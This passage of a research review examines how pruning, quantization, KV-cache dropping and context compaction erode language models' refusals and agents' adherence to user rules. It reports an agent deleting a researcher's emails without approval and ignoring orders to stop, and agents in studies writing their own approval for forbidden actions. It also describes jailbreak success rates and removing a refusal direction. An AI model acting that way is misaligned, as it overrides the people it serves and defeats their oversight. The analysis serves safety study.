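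The outlier mechanism carries over less well to pruning, which has no rounding step, so a large channel can't erase its neighbours in the same way. But Wanda may have a similar effect, because it tends to remove weights whose inputs are small on the calibration text, and refusals may depend on some of those weights.

Pruning also appears to change the refusal direction much more than weight quantization does. Chhabra and Khalili measured the cosine similarity between the directions before and after compression in Llama-2 and Llama-3. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was at least 0.99 after 8-bit or 4-bit weight quantization, but ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning to 50% sparsity. A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model. Removing it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse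 harmless ones.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* supports the same conclusion. It compared the internal features of two models' image-processing components before and after compression. In LLaVA, pruning half the weights with Wanda left 92% of the features in use, but their average cosine similarity to the originals was only 0.47. With 4-bit quantization, fewer features survived (76%), but their average similarity was higher (0.73).

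Chhabra and Khalili's results don't fit well with their conclusion that the change of direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. In both Llama models, calibrating Wanda on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on ordinary instructions (a similarity of 0.35 against 0.54 in Llama-2, and 0.73 against 0.90 in Llama-3), yet the models calibrated on refusals resisted adversarial suffixes better. A pruned model may refuse through a new direction that works about as well. The low similarities are also hard to interpret, because the method picks the most effective block and token position for each model, and in most of the pruned models it picked a different position than in the original.

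The original direction can still be useful for repair. Chhabra and Khalili strengthened it slightly in one block of each pruned model by changing the weights:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\, r r^\top W$$

Here $r$ is the dense model's refusal direction, and $\alpha$ is 0.01 or 0.02. The added term slightly increases the part of the layer's output that lies along $r$. For Llama-2 pruned with ordinary calibration, this lowered the success rate of adversarial suffixes by 41%, from 24% to about 14%, and changed accuracy on five general tests by at most 1 point. The repair undoes some of the compression because the adjusted layers are no longer sparse. The researchers didn't test whether it makes the model refuse more harmless requests, as might be expected from strengthening a refusal direction.

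It is unknown whether pruning makes refusals collapse as suddenly as KV cache quantization does, because no published study seems to have measured refusals in small steps of sparsity. Hasan and colleagues tested 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity, Li and colleagues tested 20% and 50%, and Chhabra and Khalili tested only 50%. The sharp change in the pruned vision-language model lies between 30% and 50%. Patel and colleagues came closest to a sweep by plotting the refusal rates of Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5 14B against computation per token as they pruned more channels, but they used the curves to compare pruning methods and didn't look for a threshold.

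Testing sparsity in steps of 10 or 20 points could easily miss a sudden drop in refusals. In the example with closely spaced margins, suppose every 5 points of sparsity lowered the margins by 1. Refusals would then go from nearly intact at 15% sparsity to nearly gone at 25%. Testing only 10% and 30% would show almost no harmful requests answered at the first level and almost all answered at the second, but not where between the two the refusals failed.

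## When the failure is new in kind

Failures can become more common abruptly without becoming different. Gemma-2 9B suddenly lost most of its refusals between 3 and 2 bits, but the 16-bit model already answered about 1% of the same harmful requests. Conversely, a model's accuracy may decline slowly while its typical mistake changes from lacking the correct answer to storing it but giving another. Closely spaced measurements can show that a change is abrupt, but researchers have to compare models of equal quality to show that failures are new in kind.

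### A test for new failures

Any weaker model makes more mistakes, including some that a stronger model rarely makes. A test for new failures therefore has to separate the effect of compression from the effect of simply being weaker. It has three steps:

1. Sort the failures of the dense and compressed models into types, and calculate each type's share of the total.
2. Do the same for models compressed in other ways to the same overall accuracy or perplexity.
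3. Do the same for a smaller dense model that matches the compressed model in overall quality.

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions, first in their own words and then by choosing from a list. The numbers are invented.

| | Right in own words | Wrong, but picks the right option | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large dense model | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Small dense model | 70 | 6 | 24 |
| Large model after pruning | 70 | 22 | 8 |

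Both dense models recognize the right answer in 20% of their failures, and the pruned model does in 73%. Lower accuracy can't explain the difference, because the small dense model is as inaccurate as the pruned one. This is a change in the mix of failures. A failure would be strictly new only if the large dense model almost never showed it.

Matching models by density or size would not work, because neither determines how well a pruned model predicts text. At 70% density, prediction loss on mathematics rose by 0.01 in OLMo-3 32B and by 4.0 in Gemma-3 27B, according to *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026). *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found that large pruned models had lower perplexity than dense models with about as many remaining weights.

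Chance also changes which questions a model gets wrong. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) reports that small networks of neighbouring sizes shared 65–72% of their errors, while networks of the same size trained from different random starting points shared about 70%. A different set of wrong answers is therefore weak evidence of a new kind of failure.

### Refusals lost while quality holds

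A model that refuses less often may simply be broken if its other answers have also got worse. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for models that refused less often while their other answers stayed good. The study covers 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The formats include seven levels of GGUF, which is popular for running models on personal computers, and 4-bit versions made with AWQ and GPTQ.

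Kadadekar called a combination a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points and refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine combinations qualified, and the table shows how each differed from its baseline in percentage points. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

| | BERTScore | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
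| Llama-3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Llama-3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by about 21 points under GPTQ with no change in BERTScore. The larger drops in refusals are less convincing, because a gain of 8 points in BERTScore means the model's ordinary answers also changed considerably, even if they moved closer to the references.

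The classification doesn't depend on which model judged the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of them and agreed with the original judge on 89.9%, and all nine cases kept their classification. The size of the losses is less certain, because by the original judge's labels the largest change in refusals was 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ, smaller than the largest falls in the table.

These results show a change in the mix of failures, since harmful answers became more common while ordinary answers got no worse by these measures. They don't show a strictly new kind of failure, and they include no comparison with a smaller dense model of equal quality. Quantized Llama-3.2 3B and dense Llama-3.2 1B would be a natural pair for that comparison.

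Kadadekar also built a warning index from the wording of refusals, such as how often they begin with the model's usual opening. It flagged all nine cases plus one near miss, and rated 23 of the 45 compressed combinations as low risk. But Kadadekar tuned it on these same combinations, so it needs testing on others.

### Words used but no longer defined

The closest thing to a complete test is *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026), a vocabulary study of 27 models in GGUF format. For each of 429 rare English words, one prompt asked for three sentences that included the word, and another asked for its definition. In models with fewer than 2 billion weights, the strongest quantization tested lowered the number of correct definitions by 20–67%. The number fell little in most models with more than 3 billion weights.

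Granite-4.0-H 1B shows the pattern most clearly. At about 2.6 bits per weight, it still used the requested word 89% of the time, down from 91%, but its share of correct definitions fell from 84% to 48%. It no longer identified "dirge" as an English word, yet wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". Its definitions of common words declined much less (12%, which could be chance), so a general difficulty with defining words doesn't fully explain the drop.

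Singh and colleagues also compared a damaged model with a smaller, healthy one of almost equal perplexity. Both are Qwen2.5 models with the same tokenizer, so their perplexities can be compared.

| | Perplexity | Used the word | Defined the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, 16 bits | 9.0 | 92% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 3 bits | 15.4 | 83% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 16 bits | 15.3 | 60% | 68% |

The 3B model damaged by quantization uses the words better than the intact 0.5B model but defines them worse. A single scale of quality can't explain that reversal, so quantization seems to have done something other than make the large model behave like a small one.

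But this is only one pair, and the 3B model may be unusually fragile, since its 2-bit version wrote only fragments. The usage score is also generous, because a model can copy the word from the prompt and the scorer doesn't check whether the sentence makes sense. Singh and colleagues consider the 0.5B model's usage scores unreliable, but the gap in definitions remains even if we ignore those scores.

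### Answers that slip from first place

In the best evidence from pruning, a model still recognizes answers that it no longer gives. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned Qwen3-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda and asked it factual questions in nine languages. They then considered only the questions that the unpruned model had answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. After pruning, the model still chose the right option but failed to give the answer in its own words for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

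In these cases, the right answer was often close behind the one the model gave. Its first token typically ranked third or fourth among the model's candidates, compared with a median rank of 17 for questions that the dense model had already failed.

Wen and colleagues then had each model answer 100 questions per language, ten times each, with some randomness. The table divides the questions by whether the model's default answer was right and, if not, whether the right answer appeared among the ten. The last two rows are approximate because they come from subtracting published rates.

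| | Dense | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Default answer right | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| Right answer only among the ten samples | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| Right answer never appeared | 43.0% | 43.7% |

Pruning lowered accuracy by 9 points, but the model could still answer nearly all of the newly failed questions correctly when sampled. This changed the mix of failures. Over five repetitions, sampling recovered 31.4% of the pruned model's failures, compared with 19.5% of the dense model's.

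It is less clear whether pruning is the reason. The pruned model fails many questions that the dense model could answer, and on those it is likely to come close to the right answer. A smaller dense model might have just as many near misses, but this comparison doesn't include one. Wen and colleagues did prune smaller Qwen3 models, and these more often lost the ability to recognize the answer too.

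### A preference for the wrong answer

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, usually chose the wrong answer on a sentence-completion test after Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of its MLP neurons. Each test sentence mentions two people, for example Mary and John, then names John again as the giver of a drink and stops before the recipient, who should be Mary. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, while guessing between the two names would give 50%. With 70% of the neurons removed, accuracy rose to 42.2%.

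Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads that do this task in GPT-2. All 26 were intact after the neurons were removed, but the heads that normally copy the right name now attended mostly to the wrong one. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the correct name. By contrast, removing half of the attention heads left accuracy at 45.7%, close to guessing.

This looks like a new failure in the strict sense, because the dense model rarely chose the wrong name. But pruning also raised perplexity from 11.5 to 74.6, and a weak dense model might prefer "John" simply because the name appears twice. The experiment used only one model and one random seed. Its explanation is also doubtful, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the failure to losing the largest neurons, but their method removed those with the smallest weights.

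### Confident errors and opposite shifts in bias

A stable average can hide further changes. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 11 pruning and quantization methods to Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. Even under mild compression, such as 30% sparsity with Wanda or 4-bit GPTQ, the models got wrong 22–35% of the factual questions they had previously answered correctly.

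The researchers measured the models' confidence in these new errors. They took the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each answer, then rescaled it so that answers given with a confidence of 0.5 should be right about half the time. Under mild to moderate compression, median confidence in the new errors was 0.4 to 0.6.

That is moderate confidence, and it isn't necessarily misplaced. A well-calibrated model is wrong half the time when it is 50% confident, and this analysis looks only at wrong answers. Showing a new kind of failure would require comparing these errors with the dense model's. If the dense model was much less confident in its own errors, compression would have made mistakes harder to spot.

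The changes in bias are easier to interpret. Wu and colleagues removed 15% of the blocks from Llama and tested it on WinoBias, which measures whether a model links occupations to gender. Its preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 7 points on examples about men and fell by about 9 on examples about women, so the overall score hardly changed. Rounding the weights to 3 bits with another method raised the preference by about 6 points on examples about men and lowered it by about 4 on examples about women.

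Bias sometimes changed much more for single occupations than it did overall. After 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT, Llama's stereotyped preference for "secretary" fell by 53 points, while the overall score fell by 2. The 95% confidence interval for "secretary" is −78 to −14, and picking the most extreme of many occupations exaggerates the effect. Compression moved existing biases between groups, which is a good reason to report groups separately but not evidence of a new kind of failure.

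### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, an accessible article by Ferrara (2026), claims that quantization creates hidden bias. It reports that quantized models pass the usual safety tests but produce unprompted stereotypes in roughly a quarter of their open-ended answers. The underlying paper, *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), supports a narrower conclusion.

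In the main experiment, Qwen3.6-27B answered 320 open-ended prompts in eight languages. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the open-ended answers. The table shows the results by the bits per weight Ferrara measured in each file.

| | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Unbiased answers on ambiguous BBQ questions | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
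| Stereotypes in open-ended answers | not tested | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |

The experiment has no result for the unquantized 16-bit model, which might produce stereotypes just as often, so it can't show that quantization made the model more biased. The data do show a gap in testing, because a model can score almost perfectly on multiple-choice questions about bias and still produce stereotypes when it writes freely. Ferrara acknowledges that the claim that bias rises with compression is less certain.

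A second set of prompts gives some support for such a rise. On about 960 prompts per level, the share of continuations that the same judge rated as biased rose from 13.5% at 5.2 bits to 23.0% at 2.8 bits. This difference is too large to be due to chance, but there is again no 16-bit comparison.

The article also wrongly says that file labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. In the paper, quantization shrinks the weights by that factor, and the labels overstate compression by 11–40%. The "4-bit" Qwen file, for example, uses 5.2 bits per weight.

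### Whether pruning and quantization do the same damage

Much of this evidence comes from quantization, so it matters whether pruning damages the same parts of a model. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, compared the two methods at similar perplexity. Duan used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts, and counted a feature as surviving if its activity before and after compression correlated above 0.9 on the same text.

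Duan rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2 2B to 6 bits, then used magnitude pruning to reach about the same perplexity, which took 16–18% sparsity. One measure of overlap is the number of features that both methods damaged, divided by the number that at least one damaged:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between the features damaged by pruning and those damaged by quantization was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. If the methods had damaged features independently, the overlap would have been about 0.24 and 0.37. Pruning damaged 61% of Gemma's features and quantization damaged 49%, so 0.79 is about the highest overlap possible. Pruning damaged nearly every Gemma feature that quantization did.

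The result counts against the idea that each method fails in its own way, at least for mild compression of small models. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) makes a related claim about abilities. But similar damage to features doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found that a feature's survival under pruning didn't predict how much it mattered to the model's output. It also found that Wanda preserved features up to 3.7 times better than magnitude pruning, the only pruning method Duan tested.

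Perplexity is a poor guide to this damage. In Duan's experiments, rounding Gemma's weights to 7 bits improved its perplexity by 5.6%, but 19% of its features no longer met the survival threshold.

### Where new failures are most likely

Three conditions seem to make a selective failure more likely or harder to notice. The evidence for each differs between pruning and quantization.

**The behaviour depends on few weights or directions.** For pruning, the main evidence is that Wei and colleagues nearly eliminated Llama-2's refusals by removing less than 3% of its weights. They chose those weights deliberately, so ordinary pruning may not have the same effect. For quantization, damage to the first block of Qwen2.5 7B was enough to flip most of its refusals.

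Kadadekar's measurements complicate this account. The refusal direction in every quantized model tested had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original, even in models that had lost many refusals. But cosine similarity only shows that the direction hasn't turned, so harmful prompts might still produce a weaker signal along it, or later blocks might respond to it less. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was no worse in the models that became dangerous.

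**The calibration set doesn't exercise the behaviour.** Here the direct evidence comes from pruning. Chhabra and Khalili preserved more of Llama's resistance to adversarial suffixes by calibrating Wanda on refusals. For quantization, Ferrara offers a mathematical argument. If a quantizer spends its bits where the calibration text is most sensitive to error, the variance of the error in a behaviour's margin satisfies

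$$\sigma_m^2 \geq \frac{\theta \, \|s\|^2}{C}$$

Here $s$ lists how strongly the margin depends on each weight, and $\theta$ depends on the number of bits available. $C$ measures how sensitive the calibration text is to the weights the behaviour uses. Halving $C$ doubles the minimum variance, so a behaviour the calibration text barely exercises gets less protection.

The derivation assumes that the quantizer distributes its bits ideally and that errors in different weights don't interact. Ferrara also never measures $C$ for bias, but infers that it is low from the stereotypes in open-ended answers, the same stereotypes the argument is supposed to explain.

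**The behaviour can fail while the text stays fluent.** This condition doesn't cause failures, but it makes them easy to miss. The missing definitions and lost refusals above are examples from quantization. For pruning, the clearest case is Mistral 7B at 50% sparsity, which gave far more stereotyped answers on BBQ while its perplexity hardly changed. The incoherent answers that followed Orgad and colleagues' targeted pruning are easy to spot. Yi-1.5 9B at 2 bits, which refused harmless prompts while answering harmful ones, is harder to classify because some of its apparent refusals were probably garbled text.

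## What is lost when the context is pruned

An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights, because some of its rules exist only as text in its context. Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported that in February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox, and not to act until she told it to. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, it trashed or archived hundreds of messages anyway and continued when she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer and kill its processes.

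Yue blames compaction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that the agent had to summarize its history, and she says the summary left out her instruction. When she later asked the agent about the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just restated the rule, so the reply doesn't show whether the rule was in the context during the deletions. Losing the rule also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop.

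Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested the diagnosis with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and an inbox of 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens. The agent compacted its history once it passed 100,000 tokens. The researchers ran the task 20 times up to that point, then continued each run separately with each of five neutral phrases, such as "Keep going". This gave 100 sessions, in which no message approved a deletion.

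| | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). These rates are less certain than they look because the 100 sessions come from only 20 summaries.

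In 13 sessions, deletions occurred even after a reminder of the rule, which suggests that compaction did more than remove it. In one of them, the summary had also turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional emails and spam, which a reminder of the rule does not correct. In other failures, the agent wrote its own approval or asked for confirmation while already deleting.

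### How a history becomes a summary

Tirmazi and colleagues describe the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most popular agents work in much the same way. Applied to an inbox, it goes as follows:

1. The context starts with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request, including any rule.
2. The model calls a tool, for example to list 25 emails, and the agent adds the result to the context. This repeats many times.
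3. When the context passes a set length, the agent sends the whole history to the model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
4. The summary replaces the history, and the model continues from there.
5. When the context fills up again, the model summarizes the old summary together with the newer work.

If the summary omits a rule in step 4, later summaries will lack it too unless someone restates it. The agent could return to the stored transcript each time, but Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarizing 800,000 tokens of history from scratch with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes per request. The model also has to write the summary before it knows what the user will ask next.

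The prompt for the summary is a more likely reason that rules disappear than lack of space. "Don't act until I tell you to" is only seven words long, and the summaries in Wang and colleagues' main tests averaged roughly 350 to 860 tokens. One prompt they tested, from Anthropic's documentation, asks for anything that would help to continue the task, such as its state and next steps. A list of the emails already read helps with that, but the rule against acting doesn't affect which email to read next. The prompt can't be the whole cause, though. The inbox experiment used Pi, a prompt that OpenClaw also uses, which has a section for constraints and preferences, and the summaries still left out the rule three times out of four.

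A rule's position also affects whether it survives summarization. In tool-use histories of 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss with the Pi prompt kept a rule 36% of the time when it came at the start, where people usually state their rules. It kept 57% of rules in the middle and 80% of those at the end, just before the request for a summary. More rules survived in shorter histories, around 90% at 10,000 tokens in the best cases. Summaries of the long histories had to cover ten times as much material but were hardly any longer than summaries of the short ones.

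### Violations after the rule is gone

The inbox experiment covers one rule and one model. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran nine tasks on seven models. Each session states a rule, continues with a stretch of ordinary work, and then requests something the rule forbids. For example, the rule might ban emails to anyone outside the company, and the request might be to email a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks details of the agent's action, such as the recipient's address, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

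The study covers 1,323 sessions across seven conditions. The table shows the share of sessions with a violation in three of those conditions, and each model's figure is based on 27 sessions.

| | No rule given | Rule in full context | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
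| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

In 189 sessions where the rule was still visible, no model broke it, so breaking it after compaction is a new kind of failure. But the same models did the same thing in 47% of sessions when no rule forbade it, so compaction seems mostly to return them to what they would do without instructions. DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule at all, with 16 violations against 10. Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden task look routine, but the difference could be chance.

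Violations depended on whether the summary still contained the rule. In five of the models, violations occurred in none of the 90 sessions where it did and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These counts include sessions in which planted text helped cause the omission. Three other judge models rechecked 81 compaction sessions, and their majority verdict gave almost the same rates (0% and 40%).

Chen also edited the summaries, which gives stronger evidence that omitting the rule causes the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. It also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so a history of that modest length didn't cause violations by itself.

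One model can write the summary and another can act on it. Chen tested all nine pairings of three models on the five tasks with company rules, running 15 sessions per pairing.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record in the main test evidently came from its own summaries, because it broke rules about half the time when it worked from another model's summaries. In the table, average violations range from 9% to 60% depending on which model wrote the summary, and from 29% to 55% depending on which model acted on it. This suggests that the summarizer matters more than the agent, but it doesn't support Chen's conclusion that the summarizer alone drives the failure.

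Compaction raised violations by an average of 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Safety training already teaches models to refuse many requests that violate those norms, and compaction leaves that training intact. Testing with a standard set of harmful requests could therefore miss the problem, because the rules most at risk exist only in the context.

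The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule is stored. In a separate test on three models, compaction added no violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which many agents keep outside the summary. It raised the violation rate by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory. The result for memory entries seems to conflict with Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, which explains that rules in OpenClaw's memory file survive compaction. The two can both be true, because a memory file protects a rule if the agent reloads it after each compaction, but not if the agent reads it once and then summarizes it along with everything else.

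Chen's repair, called pinning, copies the rule word for word into the context after every compaction. It reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and took about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents too cautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history. But pinning works only for rules that someone can find and quote, so it doesn't cover expectations that the user never put into words.

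### How many rules survive

Wang and colleagues measured how often rules survive summarization on a larger scale with CONPACT, a test suite that inserts 15 rules into long histories. Some rules restrict actions ("draft them and let me send them myself") and others concern style, such as using metric units. The histories come from chats, tool use and online research, and a judge model checks whether each summary still states the rule. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the rules.

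That figure is a plain average of 24 combinations of method and history, which range from 0% to 98%. Two of the methods don't write summaries, since one keeps the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens. Both lost practically every rule. GPT-5.4-mini kept 50% of rules on average, while the other methods, which used smaller or older models or none, kept about 6%. But even it was unreliable. With the Pi prompt, it kept 98% of rules in research histories and 7% in chats.

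The chats are somewhat artificial because each joins about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so a model might reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 rules that occurred naturally in requests to coding agents, and the best method kept 29% of them.

Some of the damage came before compaction, when gpt-oss-120b was already failing to follow many rules that were still in its context. The researchers asked it two-option questions to test whether it would follow each rule. In the tool-use histories, it chose the compliant answer 46% of the time with no rule, and 65% with a rule at the start of the full 100,000 tokens. After compaction, it did so between 48% and 61% of the time, depending on the method. Restating the rule after the summary raised this to at least 96%. Chen's models followed every visible rule, but probably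 in much shorter histories.

Asking for rules more explicitly helped only partly. An extra instruction to preserve every lasting constraint raised the share of rules that survived in the chats from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another. Keeping a separate list of rules worked much better. A small model read each user message as it arrived and added any lasting rule to the list, which the agent attached to every summary. Between 90% and 95% of rules survived, depending on the type of history, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. This list could also supply the rules for pinning.

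### Task scores that hide the loss

An agent that loses its rules can still do its job well. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models tasks that take hours, including reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. They varied how often compaction happened by setting it to start at different context lengths, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest, yet its scores barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were just as stable. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored clearly worse with frequent compaction, getting 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

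The program-building task has three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the summary was missing 0.92 of these rules after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth, even though the prompt had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Across all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries were missing an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4's 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.51.

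Salle and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that the agent can reread its code and notes from disk after a compaction, whereas the rules were only in the first message. Real sessions between programmers and coding agents show the same pattern. Across 44 sessions, the next summary kept 81% of 269 user instructions. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This overall survival rate is much higher than in CONPACT, perhaps partly because over a third of these instructions described features of the product, a type that CONPACT doesn't include.

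It is less clear whether the missing rules led to more violations. In runs with no earlier violation, the agents went on to break a rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had lost it (23 of 3,940) and 0.3% of cases where it hadn't (3 of 1,040). In the real sessions, the rates were 29% and 19%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Most of Claude's violations happened before its first compaction, so a rule lost in compaction can't have caused those.

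These results are compatible with Chen's. Every session in Chen's study ends with a request to do the forbidden thing, so an agent without the rule has a strong reason to break it. The program-building task includes no request to go online, and many agents finish without trying to. Losing a rule is most dangerous when the task gives the agent a reason to break it, as clearing out an inbox does.

### Gradual on average, sudden in each session

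Chen also varied the length limit for the summary. As the limit tightened from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose gradually from 7% to 28%.

In any one session, however, the loss is abrupt, because the summary either states the rule or doesn't. If a lost rule leads to a violation 38% of the time, as in Chen's main test, the two survival rates imply violation rates of 5% and 29%, close to the measured 7% and 28%. The average therefore rises mainly because more sessions lose the rule completely, and there is little sign that agents partly remember it. Summaries lose their rules at different lengths in different sessions, so the average changes gradually. Under KV cache quantization, by contrast, most of Gemma's refusals disappeared at the same step, from 3 bits to 2.

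Repeated compaction adds to the loss. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. Salle and colleagues' longer runs show how the loss develops. Their first summaries kept 69% of the rules. If every later compaction also kept each remaining rule with a probability of 69%, independently of what happened before, the share left after $n$ compactions would be

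$$0.69^n$$

This predicts far too few surviving rules, as the table shows. The last column gives an alternative in which 40% of rules belong to runs that keep a rule 99% of the time at each compaction, and the other 60% belong to runs that keep it half the time.

| Compaction | Rules still in the summary | Same chance every time | Two kinds of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 69% | 69% | 70% |
| 10th | 36% | 2% | 36% |
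| 15th | 20% | 0.4% | 34% |
| 30th | 12% | under 0.01% | 30% |

The mixture matches the first and tenth compactions only because its numbers were chosen to match them, but it shows how differences between models could slow the average loss. Runs that lose rules easily lose them early, while the rest keep theirs. The large gap between Claude and GPT-5.3-Codex makes this plausible.

After the tenth compaction, the mixture predicts that more rules survive than actually do. One likely reason is that the data that late come mostly from the GPT models, which compact more often than Claude and lose more rules. A rule might also become less likely to be lost once it is in a summary, because the model then has a short, explicit statement to copy into the next one. Tracking individual rules from one summary to the next, separately for each model, would show how much each explanation contributes.

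### Dropping tokens from the KV cache

Some systems prune the context inside the model by deleting the stored keys and values of tokens that attract little attention. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) tested how this affects refusals in Llama-3.1 8B. The tests used FastKV, which lets every token through the first layers and then passes only the most important ones to the later layers. In these tests it kept 25%. The jailbreaks came from AdvPrompter, which trains a second model to write persuasive additions to harmful requests.

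When the second model was also Llama, dropping tokens raised the attack success rate from 44% to 51%. With jailbreaks written by a Mistral model, the rate rose from 30% to 63%. Both results are averages over ten random seeds.

According to Ni and Lao, the persuasive text attracts most of the attention, so the method drops the harmful words and the later layers no longer have enough evidence to refuse. This is the same weakness as in compaction, at a smaller scale, because neither method considers safety when choosing what to keep. But Ni and Lao counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, and a model that has lost the harmful words may answer a different, harmless question. Without a judge of how useful the answers are, we can't tell how much of the increase is real danger. Ni and Lao also compared only one retention level with the full cache, so we can't tell whether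 refusals fail gradually or suddenly as more tokens are dropped.

### When removing text makes a model safer

The right choice of tokens can reverse the effect. Ni and Lao changed FastKV so that it is more likely to drop tokens linked to harmful requests. They computed a "harm direction" the way other researchers compute a refusal direction, but from the keys in one layer. Each token then gets the score

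$$\text{score}_t = a_t - \lambda \, \bar{a} \, h_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the token's importance according to FastKV, $\bar{a}$ is the average importance, $h_t$ measures how far past a set threshold the token's key lies along the harm direction, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the average importance is 1 and a token has importance 1.5 and $h_t$ = 0.1. With $\lambda$ = 10, its score falls to 0.5, so the method will probably drop it. The first four tokens and the most important 30% are exempt from the penalty.

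| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary FastKV) | 68% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 30 | at most 17% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 300 | 78% |

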